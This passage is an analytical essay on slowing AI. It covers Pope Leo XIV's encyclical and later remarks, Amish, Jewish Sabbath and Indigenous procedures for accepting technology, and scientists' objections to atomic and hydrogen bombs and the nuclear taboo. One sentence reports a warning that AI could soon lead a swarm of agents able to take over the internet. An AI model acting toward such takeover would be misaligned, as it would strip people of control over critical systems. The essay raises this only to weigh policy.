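Leo's call to "disarm" AI, in paragraph 110, attracted more attention. The Star's *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI* (2026) compares it to the Church's support for nuclear disarmament and quotes his explanation that AI must be freed from logics that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion, and death". The comparison is loose, because a country that disarms gives up its warheads, whereas Leo wants people to keep AI and give up certain purposes. Inspectors can count the remaining warheads but can't count purposes, although a treaty could ban particular uses, such as weapons that choose their own targets.

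Paragraph 111 concerns the duty of developers. The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) reports that the encyclical calls on them to work for the common good rather than profit. According to the excerpts in Universitas, this requires clearly defined responsibilities for each of the people who design, develop, use and rely on an AI system. A developer could not excuse a harmful system by saying that its customers chose how to use it. Putting the common good before profit is harder, because a company that gives up profit may lose its investors to one that does not.

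### Slower adoption and slower development

Paragraph 106 of the encyclical refers to a slower pace in adopting AI, which is narrower than the general slowdown some news reports describe. Schools, hospitals and employers adopt models that already exist, so a hospital could wait three years before letting AI read its scans while the developer trained several new models. Winfield, in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, writes that Leo used the encyclical to call for robust regulation and "a slowdown of the technology". The PBS headline, which mentioned only "robust regulation", was closer to the text.

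Paragraph 107 goes further because it refers to politics that can slow things down. A government with that ability could also use it to slow the training of new models. But one can want governments to have such an Off Switch without wanting them to use it now. The campaign group PauseAI promoted the encyclical in *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo* alongside its own work helping citizens demand a pause. PauseAI can fairly say that paragraph 107 leaves room for a pause, but neither paragraph includes a call for one.

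Slower adoption would slow development somewhat, because customers' money helps pay for training. But the effect could be small while investors are willing to cover a company's losses.

### What the Pope later said about a pause

The question became urgent in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for a slowdown. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) reports that Leo had been talking about a pause long before that. In *Experts* (Christian, 2026), two Catholic experts on AI said the leaders' calls were worth heeding.

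On 28 September, on the flight home from France, a journalist asked Leo what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophe. Winfield reports that Leo denied that experts' concerns were "fake news", a few weeks after President Trump had called such fears a hoax. Leo said that people needed to sit down and talk, but that he was not in panic mode and slept at night. According to OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), he said he was relatively optimistic and that the Vatican was promoting dialogue and study so that AI would never become able to destroy humanity. In these reported remarks, he did not endorse a pause.

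A month later, on 30 October, he had an obvious opportunity to call for a pause when he addressed AI researchers at a Vatican meeting organised with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for one. The Associated Press reports that he called it "most urgent" to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways to challenge decisions and compensate people for harm. Again, the reports of his speech include no call for a pause.

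Leo's position is mainly about who should have the power to slow AI down. Its weakness is timing. Winfield also reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the whole internet. Governments rarely set up an effective international institution in a year. If Amodei is even roughly right, the institutions Leo wants would come too late unless developers waited for them, so Leo's own priority gives him a reason to support a pause.

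He was firmer about one limit, telling the researchers that "certain decisions must never be delegated". Catholic Culture quotes him as saying that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under informed and responsible human oversight. Forbidding delegation is slightly different from requiring oversight. An officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by a machine is overseeing the decision, but may have delegated most of it, particularly if he has only a few seconds to consider each name.

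### Invention as a share in creation

The scriptures that contain the warning of Babel also praise inventors. In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own image just after creating the world, and many Jews and Christians conclude that people resemble him partly in being able to create. In a rabbinic story, a Roman governor asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are finer. Akiva, who suspects a trap, says that human works are, and shows him ears of wheat and loaves of bread. People cannot live well on the wheat God made until someone bakes it into bread.

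Leo accepts this side of the tradition. According to Brookings, he said in December 2025 that human beings are called to be "co-workers in the work of creation", and contrasted this with passively consuming what AI generates. The remark supports invention, but it is also a reason to object to a machine that does all the creating, since its users would have no share in the work.

The Book of Exodus shows that technical skill does little to determine whether people use it well. God fills the craftsman Bezalel with the spirit of God so that he can work in gold, silver and bronze for the sanctuary. In the next chapter, the Israelites melt down their gold earrings, make a calf and worship it. Both projects require skill in working gold, but they differ in what the people think they have made and what they do with it.

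A developer can therefore find a text to support almost any project, and its opponents can find one against it. Believers can draw on scripture to ask who shares in the work and whom it serves, but it contains no answer to whether a 1 per cent chance of disaster is too high, so they have to decide that in the same way as everyone else.

### Critics and defenders

*AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technological innovation, complains that Leo focuses so much on AI's dangers that he understates how far it can improve people's lives. It also says he largely overlooks the policies needed to spread AI widely. By contrast, ICLRS, a centre for law and religion, interprets the encyclical as Leo's rejection of both enthusiasm and fear, and says he asks instead whose city people are building.

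That fairly describes what Leo set out to do, but it answers only half of the complaint, because a person can ask the right question and still give the benefits too little weight. If an AI system detects cancers that doctors miss, a hospital that adopts it slowly will lose some patients. Leo's call for slower adoption is most convincing where mistakes are hard to detect or harm people who cannot complain, as with the border controls he mentioned in October, and least convincing for a tool that doctors can test against known results.

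The Objective's *Babel Without Jerusalem* (2026) accepts the choice between the two cities but says that Leo devotes almost the whole text to warning against Babel and very little to explaining how to rebuild Jerusalem. It also criticises his economics of work and says he should have considered how AI could help the Church with its own mission. Leo had anticipated part of this criticism. At the presentation he said that disarming AI was not enough and that "we must build", and he recalled how communities in northern Peru had rebuilt after the floods of 2017, as OSV News reports. But people rebuilding after a flood already know what they need to build. When Leo spoke to the researchers five months later, he was still asking which institutions could do the job, which suggests that The Objective had found a real gap.

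Some Catholics doubt that a pope can affect the pace of AI. In 2025 Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard builds AI products for the Church, told Religion News Service that a pope who appealed for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time", because the United States and China were racing each other. Brookings also finds it unclear how much Leo's comments will influence governments and businesses, although it notes that there are 1.4 billion Catholics and that no other leader has a comparable platform. Experts told PBS that the encyclical would probably become a benchmark in the debate, but a benchmark changes a company's behavior only if someone with power over the company, such as a regulator, a customer or its own staff, holds the company to it.

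### What a non-believer can accept

The Washington Examiner admits that the encyclical has weaknesses but insists that its principles "are not meant only for believers". This is true of much of the encyclical. An atheist can agree that companies should answer for the machines they build and that efficiency is a poor measure of a life. The Buddhist advice to examine one's motives also doesn't require belief in gods or rebirth.

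Stewardship loses more when it is restated in secular terms. A non-believer can say that people hold the world in trust for future generations rather than for God. But believers hold that God sees what the trustees do and will call them to account, which people who do not yet exist cannot do. Governments would have to supervise the trustees instead, for example by giving someone the right to sue on behalf of future generations.

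The value Leo XIV places on limits is the hardest part to share. Paragraphs 118 to 122 of the encyclical follow a discussion of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, and their heading links "the limit" with "the grandeur of the human person". Rowlands says that some people respond to the present crisis by wishing to overcome their humanity and become "our own gods", and that Leo instead presents human freedom as a gift.

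Many non-believers would accept the argument for some limits. People who needed nothing from each other might have little reason for friendship, and a climber who could not fall would have less to be proud of at the top. Death is different because Christians can accept a natural death without believing that they lose everything. They hope for eternal life, and Leo's next heading refers to an authentic "more than human" that comes through grace. Bostrom's average person has 40 years left and no such hope. If superintelligence could give that person another thousand years, the Christian argument for accepting human limits would lack the promise of eternal life that makes death bearable.

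## How communities decide which technologies to accept

Leo XIV wanted people to adopt AI more slowly but did not say which institutions should set the pace. Some communities have decided for generations which technologies to accept. The Old Order Amish, a Christian group living mostly in the United States, decide together which devices their members may own. Observant Jews own the same devices as their neighbours but do not use many of them on the weekly Sabbath. In 2020 a mainly Indigenous working group published guidelines under which developers would involve communities before building AI systems for them.

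### How an Amish church tries out a device

Each of some 2,600 Amish churches decides for itself which technologies to accept, according to Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, writes that a typical church district has sixteen to twenty households and is usually led by a bishop, two ministers and a deacon.

The Technium's *Amish Hackers* describes how an Amish community usually comes to adopt a new device. A member who wants one explains to the bishop how it would fit Amish life. The bishop lets him try it, provided he will give it up if the church finds that it does him no good or hurts others. His family, neighbours and ministers then watch what happens. Some Amish got credit cards this way, but the bishops noticed that farmers were overspending and that their families had to rescue them from debt. The elders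 then ruled against the cards.

The Amish judge a technology by its effect on the community. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, told Michigan Public (2013) that they ask whether a device will "bolster our life together" or tear it down. *Amish Technology* (Wetmore, 2007) finds a stricter test, under which a technology must reinforce Amish values and not merely be compatible with them. Neither test depends on whether a technology is natural. Many Amish farmers, for example, plant genetically modified corn because its stalks break less often, which lets them keep harvesting with old equipment and family labour.

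Twice a year, before communion, the members of an Amish district review their *Ordnung*, a body of mostly unwritten rules. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. Nolt says the burden of proof is always on change, whereas The Technium says the Amish let people try things until someone proves harm. Both can be accurate, because an established rule stands unless members agree to change it, but people can experiment where no rule exists yet.

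Members have equal votes, but the bishop has more power because he manages the agenda. He can delay a decision or ignore a device that is spreading quietly. According to Kraybill, leaders have the final word.

### The telephone

In the early 1900s some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones on party lines shared by several farms. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Old Order man's account of what went wrong. Two women were gossiping about a third, who had picked up her receiver and heard them. The quarrel came before the church, and in about 1910 the bishops and ministers decided that members should not have telephones. Some refused to give theirs up. The church split that year and lost a fifth of its members. The group that left blames the split more on a dispute over shunning, the avoidance of people whom the church has expelled, than on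 the telephone.

The Amish later partly reversed their ban on telephones. Families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes, where members could call a vet but were unlikely to stand in the cold chatting. The church had identified easy private conversation inside the home as the harmful feature and removed only that.

Amish churches treat electricity in much the same way. A cable from the public grid would let a household plug in anything, so many workshops run their saws and sanders on compressed air from a diesel engine. In a summary of Wetmore's article on the website Peaceful Societies, a minister remarks that nobody has yet "figured out how to run a television with an air compressor". Because the equipment itself limits what people can run, nobody has to check what each family plugs in. Inverters, which turn a diesel engine's output into ordinary current, weaken this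 limit because they could power a television too.

With mobile phones, Amish churches faced the question of whether they could still withdraw a device that people had come to rely on. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites without landlines. After 2007 the phones also gave users access to the internet, which was already taboo. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had replaced their mobile phones with a box that connects an ordinary cordless telephone to the wireless network, without texting or internet access. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a similar device in a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. It was a bulky telephone in a plywood box, powered by a van's cigarette lighter. The whole crew shared it and could hear every call.

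Ems also repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their churches forbade it. She interprets this as freedom to adapt tools to one's work. The historian David Weaver-Zercher, reviewing her book in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish*, compares that interpretation to being told that his son respects his values "because he only violates my rules when I'm not looking". He describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against the internet but rarely stop business owners from using it discreetly. The deal keeps the peace, but the church never learns the full result of its trial, since phones are easier to hide from neighbours than cars.

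Some Amish churches already allow technologies that give their members access to AI. Erik German visited Daniel Wengerd, a minister in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church bans smartphones and social media but permits flip phones and filtered internet access. Wengerd had used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine. According to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, Lewis Wengerd, who is 21, researched an excavating machine by calling ChatGPT on a flip phone. A local expert estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and that fewer than a tenth of those have tried generative AI, which would be under 2,000 people out of 40,000. But a smartphone ban doesn't prevent members from calling a chatbot on an ordinary phone, so the churches will have to decide whether to accept chatbots.

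### The Sabbath as regular abstention

Jewish law allows people to own a telephone but regulates when they may use it. From Friday evening until Saturday night, observant Jews refrain from 39 classes of work listed in the Mishnah, a law collection from about 200 CE. The Mishnah passage in Sefaria's *Electricity* includes kindling and extinguishing a fire, building, writing two letters, and striking the hammer blow that completes an object.

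Rabbis extend the list of acts forbidden on Shabbat by analogy. If a new act works differently from a listed one but has the same purpose and result, they forbid it as a derivative. Watering a plant, for example, is a derivative of sowing because both make things grow. Electricity was harder to classify. *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat and Yom Tov* (Broyde and Jachter, 2015) quotes a Talmudic encyclopedia as saying that electricity has no direct precedent in the Talmud. Incandescent bulbs were easier to classify because their filaments glow with heat. Yeshivat Har Etzion (2022) reports that the authorities agree that switching one on is forbidden, and that most of them class it as kindling.

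Many other appliances have no glowing filament. Rabbi Avraham Karelitz, known as the Chazon Ish, argued that anyone who completes an electrical circuit is building something. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach objected that building has to be meant to last, whereas people turn appliances on and off all the time. *The Use of Electricity on Shabbat* (2025) agrees with Auerbach, comparing the use of a switch to opening a door, which is not building. Auerbach's objection seems the better argument, and he concluded that using electricity was not in itself forbidden. But he generally did not permit it, because he feared that people would go on to switch on light bulbs. Observant communities have kept the practice while their scholars disagree about the reason for it, so a rule can evidently last without an agreed justification. The lack of one also makes it hard to tell when the rule is no longer needed.

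Jewish law has some protection against needless prohibitions. An essay on Sefaria cites the principle that a rabbi may not forbid what is permitted, just as he may not permit what is forbidden. Saving a life also overrides the Sabbath, so a doctor may drive to an emergency. Jonas's rule of prioritizing the bad forecast has no comparable check on excessive caution.

Engineers have found many ways to get the benefit of a machine without doing work forbidden on the Sabbath. A timer set on Friday turns on the lights, and a Sabbath lift stops at every floor without anyone pressing a button. Other devices rely on indirect causes, which the law treats more leniently. Hidabroot, a Jewish outreach site, argues that flipping an ordinary switch is a direct cause, like opening a dam, rather than an indirect one, like removing a shield from the path of an arrow.

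To judge these workarounds, people have to decide what the rule is for. A fully automated house is acceptable if the rule only forbids certain acts. But if the rule is meant to give people a day on which they stop managing the world, someone who instructs an AI agent on Friday to answer messages all Saturday has missed the point. Jewish law can account for this, because an act outside the 39 classes may still conflict with the separate command to rest. But that command is much vaguer than the list, so people can settle fewer arguments with it.

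### An Indigenous protocol for AI

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Workshops Position Paper* (2020) starts earlier, with the design of the technology. It grew out of two workshops in 2019. The group had more than 30 participants from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific, according to the University of Hawaiʻi. The group uses "protocol" to mean a customary set of rules for behavior.

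The guidelines in P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design* have no legal force. They are for any group that wants to develop AI ethically and takes "ethical" to mean in line with Indigenous perspectives. Such a group should work in partnership with the specific Indigenous communities that its system will serve. Reading the guidelines or hiring one Indigenous adviser would not be enough, because the guidelines are not meant to replace lasting relationships with particular communities.

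The partnership covers what the system is for and how it would help care for the community. Systems made by, with or for Indigenous people should be accountable to those people first. Each community's own protocols should also determine an AI system's standing in the community's relationships with people, animals and land. The strongest demand is that communities control how others collect, analyse and use their data, and decide when to share it and when to protect it.

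This works best when the community is easy to identify. The makers of a speech recogniser for one Indigenous language know whom to ask, and they cannot easily build it without recordings that the speakers could withhold. A frontier model affects thousands of communities, and its developer could not form a partnership with each one. The guidelines also do not settle who speaks for a community whose members disagree.

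### Where the procedures break

| | Amish church | Sabbath law | Indigenous guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A member's request and a trial that neighbours watch | A new device and 39 old classes of work | A developer's plan and a community's protocols |
| Who decides | Baptised members, steered by their leaders | Rabbis whose rulings a community follows | The community on its data, both partners on the design |
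| What comes out | Acceptance, refusal or an altered device | A rule for one day in seven | A shared design, or no access to the data |
| Where it breaks | Use that nobody can see | Machines that work without a human act | Developers who never ask |

The Amish procedure depends on people agreeing to be bound by it. Commonweal's *Opting Out* explains that they choose baptism, typically in their late teens or early twenties, and pledge to follow the *Ordnung* for life. MIT Technology Review cites Kraybill's figure that more than 90 per cent of Amish young people accept. This figure may overstate how freely they consent, because they have had little formal schooling and a baptised member whom the church later expels may lose the company of family and friends. Some of them probably stay because they would lose too much by leaving.

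Close-knit communities can also enforce silence. Smith (2026), in *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country*, reports that Katie Troyer, an Amish woman in Ohio, told a meeting of more than 100 Amish people that church leaders often make things worse for victims of sexual abuse who speak out. One bishop faces a criminal charge for allegedly failing to report suspected abuse. These cases don't discredit a decision about telephones, but a church whose members are afraid to contradict its leaders will get poor information from its trials of new technology, because people harmed by a device may not say so. Billig and Zook, in *The Functionalist Problem in Kraybill's Riddle of Amish Culture*, complain that many scholars find a useful function in everything the Amish do and treat power as a minor factor. Their criticism applies to decisions about what is good for the community, because someone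 has to make that judgment on the community's behalf.

People who refuse a technology also need the majority to accommodate them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. The Christian Century's *Postmodern Amish* quotes the court's view that nobody should condemn an odd way of life that "interferes with no rights or interests of others". Officials can unintentionally make refusal difficult by offering a service only online. In September 2026, an Amish man in Minnesota reportedly went to jail in a dispute over an electronic permit, according to CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026).

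The Amish also rely on outsiders for knowledge. In CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, Wetmore writes that they "use us as an experiment". The Technium estimates that they adopt things about fifty years after everyone else, when the drawbacks are clear, so others have to try them first. Their rules, like those of the Sabbath, mostly govern how people use machines that others have already invented. A district that keeps AI out of its homes still cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model, and refusing to use that model would not protect the district from a catastrophe.

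### What a society of strangers could borrow

The conditional trial would be the easiest practice to adopt elsewhere. A school could try an AI tutor for one year after agreeing on what to watch for, such as whether pupils still ask each other for help. The school would remove the tutor at the end of the year unless parents and teachers voted to keep it. Those who wanted to keep it would have to make the case, and the decision would stay with the people closest to its effects, as the Catholic principle of subsidiarity recommends. A waiting period at an AI company could use the same default. The school could also follow the example of the plywood telephone and buy a tutor that runs only on a shared classroom screen.

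People can agree to a regular day without a technology even if they disagree about whether the technology is good. This works better as a shared rule than as a private habit, because someone who ignores messages on Saturday misses little if everyone else ignores them too. A hospital that switched off its diagnostic AI for one routine session a week would also learn whether its doctors could still manage without it, and therefore whether it was still free to give the system up.

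The agreement behind Amish decisions about technology would be hard to reproduce among strangers. Risse (2023), in *Learning from the Amish*, argues that technology should be as central to mainstream politics as it is to the Amish. But an Amish district can judge a device by its effect on the community because its members largely agree on what the community is for. Citizens of a large country do not, so they would have to use votes or separate local rules to decide questions that the Amish settle through shared faith. They also cannot watch each other as closely, and most would not want to.

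The Technium observes that modern societies are good at trying things but bad at giving them up, except as individuals. The Amish method requires a community to do both, so it suits technologies that people can withdraw. An Amish church could tell its members to hand back their credit cards, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, however carefully it monitors the effects.

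## Nuclear weapons: scientists' objections, taboo and prohibition

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs asked their government not to use them, and later not to build a much larger bomb. Since then, presidents and generals have avoided using nuclear weapons in war, and churches and governments have declared them forbidden. Building a weapon and using it are separate acts, so a moral objection may restrain one without restraining the other.

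### Leaving and petitioning

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In a memoir excerpted as *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 where General Leslie Groves, who led the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up their own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

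Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason, and he wondered why they stayed. Most often they told him they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers if they left. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

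The project lost one physicist when Rotblat left. Security officers had compiled a dossier that made him out to be a spy. Their chief admitted that it was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and they agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore never had to answer his reasons, whereas people who resign from AI companies today can publish theirs. Forty years later, Rotblat was not sure that he would act differently in the same situation, because people seemed to him to abandon their morality once a war began.

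In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory advised the government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, mostly on strategic grounds (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They argued that other countries already knew the basic physics, so the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. Science offered no defence against the weapon, so protection could come only from an international agreement with real controls. But few countries would trust a government that had secretly built such a bomb and suddenly dropped it. The scientists therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

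The Franck Report also argued that if an agreement was impossible, an arms race was certain, and the United States should delay its start by keeping other countries guessing whether the bomb worked. The case against a surprise attack therefore holds whether or not an agreement is possible, but the case for a demonstration holds only if one is.

Franck and his colleagues came closest to a moral argument when they discussed poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas but did not use them, and polls showed that Americans would disapprove of using gas even to shorten the war. The scientists considered this aversion partly irrational, since gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets, but thought Americans might well feel the same about atomic bombs if they knew what the bombs did. Five days later, a panel of senior project scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi,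 advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then organised a petition. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) described an early draft as resting on "purely moral considerations", because arguments from expediency pointed both ways and needed more space than a petition allowed. He and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), on 17 July. They asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities first. America's lead in atomic power, they wrote, "brings with it the obligation of restraint". Woodruff likewise says that reverence matters most where people have great power over others.

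Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found lists of its signers in the same archive file. The lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date their employment ended. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

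### The report against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, scientists who objected to the hydrogen bomb had a formal part in the decision about building it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, within the three or four years that the Franck Report had predicted. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, then asked its advisers whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". In this design, an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no limit in principle. Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

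The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met on the last weekend of October. Eight of its nine members attended, and none of them would endorse an effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. They did not object to nuclear weapons in general, since in the same report they called for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. They also thought the Super could probably be built, and gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. They disagreed about how firmly to refuse, and attached two separate statements.

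| | Majority annex | Minority annex |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley, Oppenheimer | Fermi, Rabi |
| Main reason | The danger to humanity outweighs any military advantage | Starting to develop the weapon is wrong on basic ethical principles |
| Commitment | Never build it | Invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it |
| If the Soviets used one | Retaliate with atomic bombs | Retaliate with atomic bombs |

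Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", which sounds like a reason never to build it, yet they would have let the decision depend on what other countries did. The majority concluded that the United States should never build it, even though they reached that conclusion by weighing its dangers against its military advantages, a balance that could change.

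The historians Galison and Bernstein point out a gap in the minority's position. If a Soviet refusal to join the pledge would justify building the Super, America must have needed one for something, but Fermi and Rabi did not say what. They also thought the pledge might work without inspectors, because nobody could develop a Super without testing it and other countries would probably detect a test.

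Much of the moral force came from James Conant, the president of Harvard, who opposed the Super "on moral grounds" during the Saturday session. When Oliver Buckley of Bell Laboratories saw no moral difference between a weapon and a much bigger one, Conant replied that there were grades of morality. Fermi and Rabi favoured going ahead on Saturday but had changed their minds by Sunday. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. The committee's opposition formed quickly and could also soften. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the committee had told the AEC that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent".

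### Why the moral argument lost

The AEC's commissioners voted three to two against the Super, and in December their advisers again advised against it. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, announcing in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) that he had told the AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

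Senator Brien McMahon gave the fullest reply to the moral argument in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He saw no moral difference between one explosion that devastated 1,000 square miles and the 143 atomic bombs that would do the same. He also accused the objectors of inconsistency, arguing that they had no reason to single out the Super if it could do no more than existing bombs, and that its military value was decisive if it could do far more.

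The charge of inconsistency can be answered, because a weapon can kill many more civilians without helping a country do anything it needs to do. In December, Lee DuBridge, one of the majority, made a rough comparison of the Super with atomic bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. By his estimate, about 30 atomic bombs would be enough for any realistic target. Each Super would use materials that could make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the same destruction.

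The objectors had accepted the bombing of cities and had just asked for more atomic bombs, which made McMahon's question about the moral line harder to answer. DuBridge answered that a country whose moral position was already bad should improve it. That is a reason to stop somewhere, but not specifically at the hydrogen bomb. The objectors could have added, as Simons says of the law on brain death, that societies sometimes need a sharp line where there is only a gradual transition. The hydrogen bomb would have been a convenient place to draw one because crossing it would have required an enormous explosion, which would have been hard to hide.

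Soviet competition did more damage to their case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" that the Soviet Union might have the weapon when the United States did not, said an American refusal would stop no one else, and concluded that the military reasons decisively outweighed any moral objections. Galison and Bernstein describe how Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner who wanted the Super, pressed the same point in writing on his colleague Henry Smyth. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could probably build one and might try. When Strauss asked whether America could risk not having one, Smyth wrote, "I don't know". Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whom Truman greatly trusted, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

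Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, also used the objectors' own record against them, reminding the president that in June 1945 a panel including some of them had called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects to study.

Acheson was probably right about the Soviets. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design their hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the majority's case did not depend on Soviet goodwill, because they thought atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. In November 1952 the United States tested a bomb that used only fission and was more than thirty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which suggests that refusing the Super would have been less dangerous than McMahon feared. Truman never offered the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed,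 so nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted it.

The way Truman decided also kept the moral argument from the people most likely to respond to it. The advisers had asked him to declassify enough for a public statement, and Conant had said that any decision would last only if the country accepted it morally. Truman instead forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public. Rabi later regretted that the advisers had gone home after their October meeting while the Super's supporters lobbied. According to Oxford University Press, Truman had made up his mind before his special committee of three met with him for seven minutes. He secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March, according to The New York Review of Books.

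The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion fuel the following August. The scientists' objections had prevented neither the use of the atomic bomb nor the building of the hydrogen bomb.

### The taboo on use

Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, although nuclear powers have since lost wars. The usual explanation is deterrence. A government that attacks a nuclear power must expect retaliation, which may be why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2007) argues that deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or Iraq, which had none to retaliate with. She thinks American leaders also held back because they, their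 allies and the public had come to see nuclear weapons as a separate class of weapon that a civilised country does not use.

Some of her best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, which strongly suggests that they felt constrained by it.

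Documents from the Korean War support several explanations for why the bomb was not used. A Canadian government memorandum of December 1950, described in University of Toronto Libraries' *Korea and the Atomic Bomb*, contrasts an anxious public with military authorities who saw the bomb as "just another weapon". Canadian officials feared that using it would strain the Western alliance and waste it in a region of secondary importance. Truman did not rule it out. A few days before the memorandum, according to the *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952), he said that anyone who possesses a weapon implicitly considers using it. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records that General Collins doubted the bomb's usefulness on purely practical grounds. Communist troops had dug in along 150 miles of front, and a recent test had shown that well-entrenched men could survive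 close to an explosion.

Moral and practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons are hard to separate because one person's moral objection can become another's practical problem. A president without scruples would still hesitate to use a nuclear weapon if it meant losing allies who objected morally. A taboo can therefore restrain leaders who do not share it. But leaders may also hold back for reasons unrelated to anyone's moral objections, either because they fear setting a precedent that others would follow or because conventional weapons are good enough.

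### What the public would accept

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether Americans treat the use of nuclear weapons as forbidden. Members of the public read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and chose between a nuclear and a conventional strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success. About a fifth of respondents preferred it when the conventional strike had the same chance, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance. People who opposed nuclear use mostly feared that it would set a precedent.

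*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) followed with a harsher experiment. In its scenario, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier, and an American invasion of Iran has stalled. Continuing to Tehran would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative is to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city. Different groups of participants read about different attacks on the city.

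| Attack on Mashhad | Expected Iranian civilian deaths | Preferred the attack to the march on Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 47.7% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67.3% |

About 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, even with 2 million deaths. When the number of deaths was the same, support for the nuclear attack was about 12 points lower than for the conventional one, so some people did object to the weapon itself. But a twentyfold increase in deaths reduced support by only 8 points, and a majority preferred the smaller nuclear attack. Most of these respondents were weighing one set of lives against another, which a taboo is supposed to prevent.

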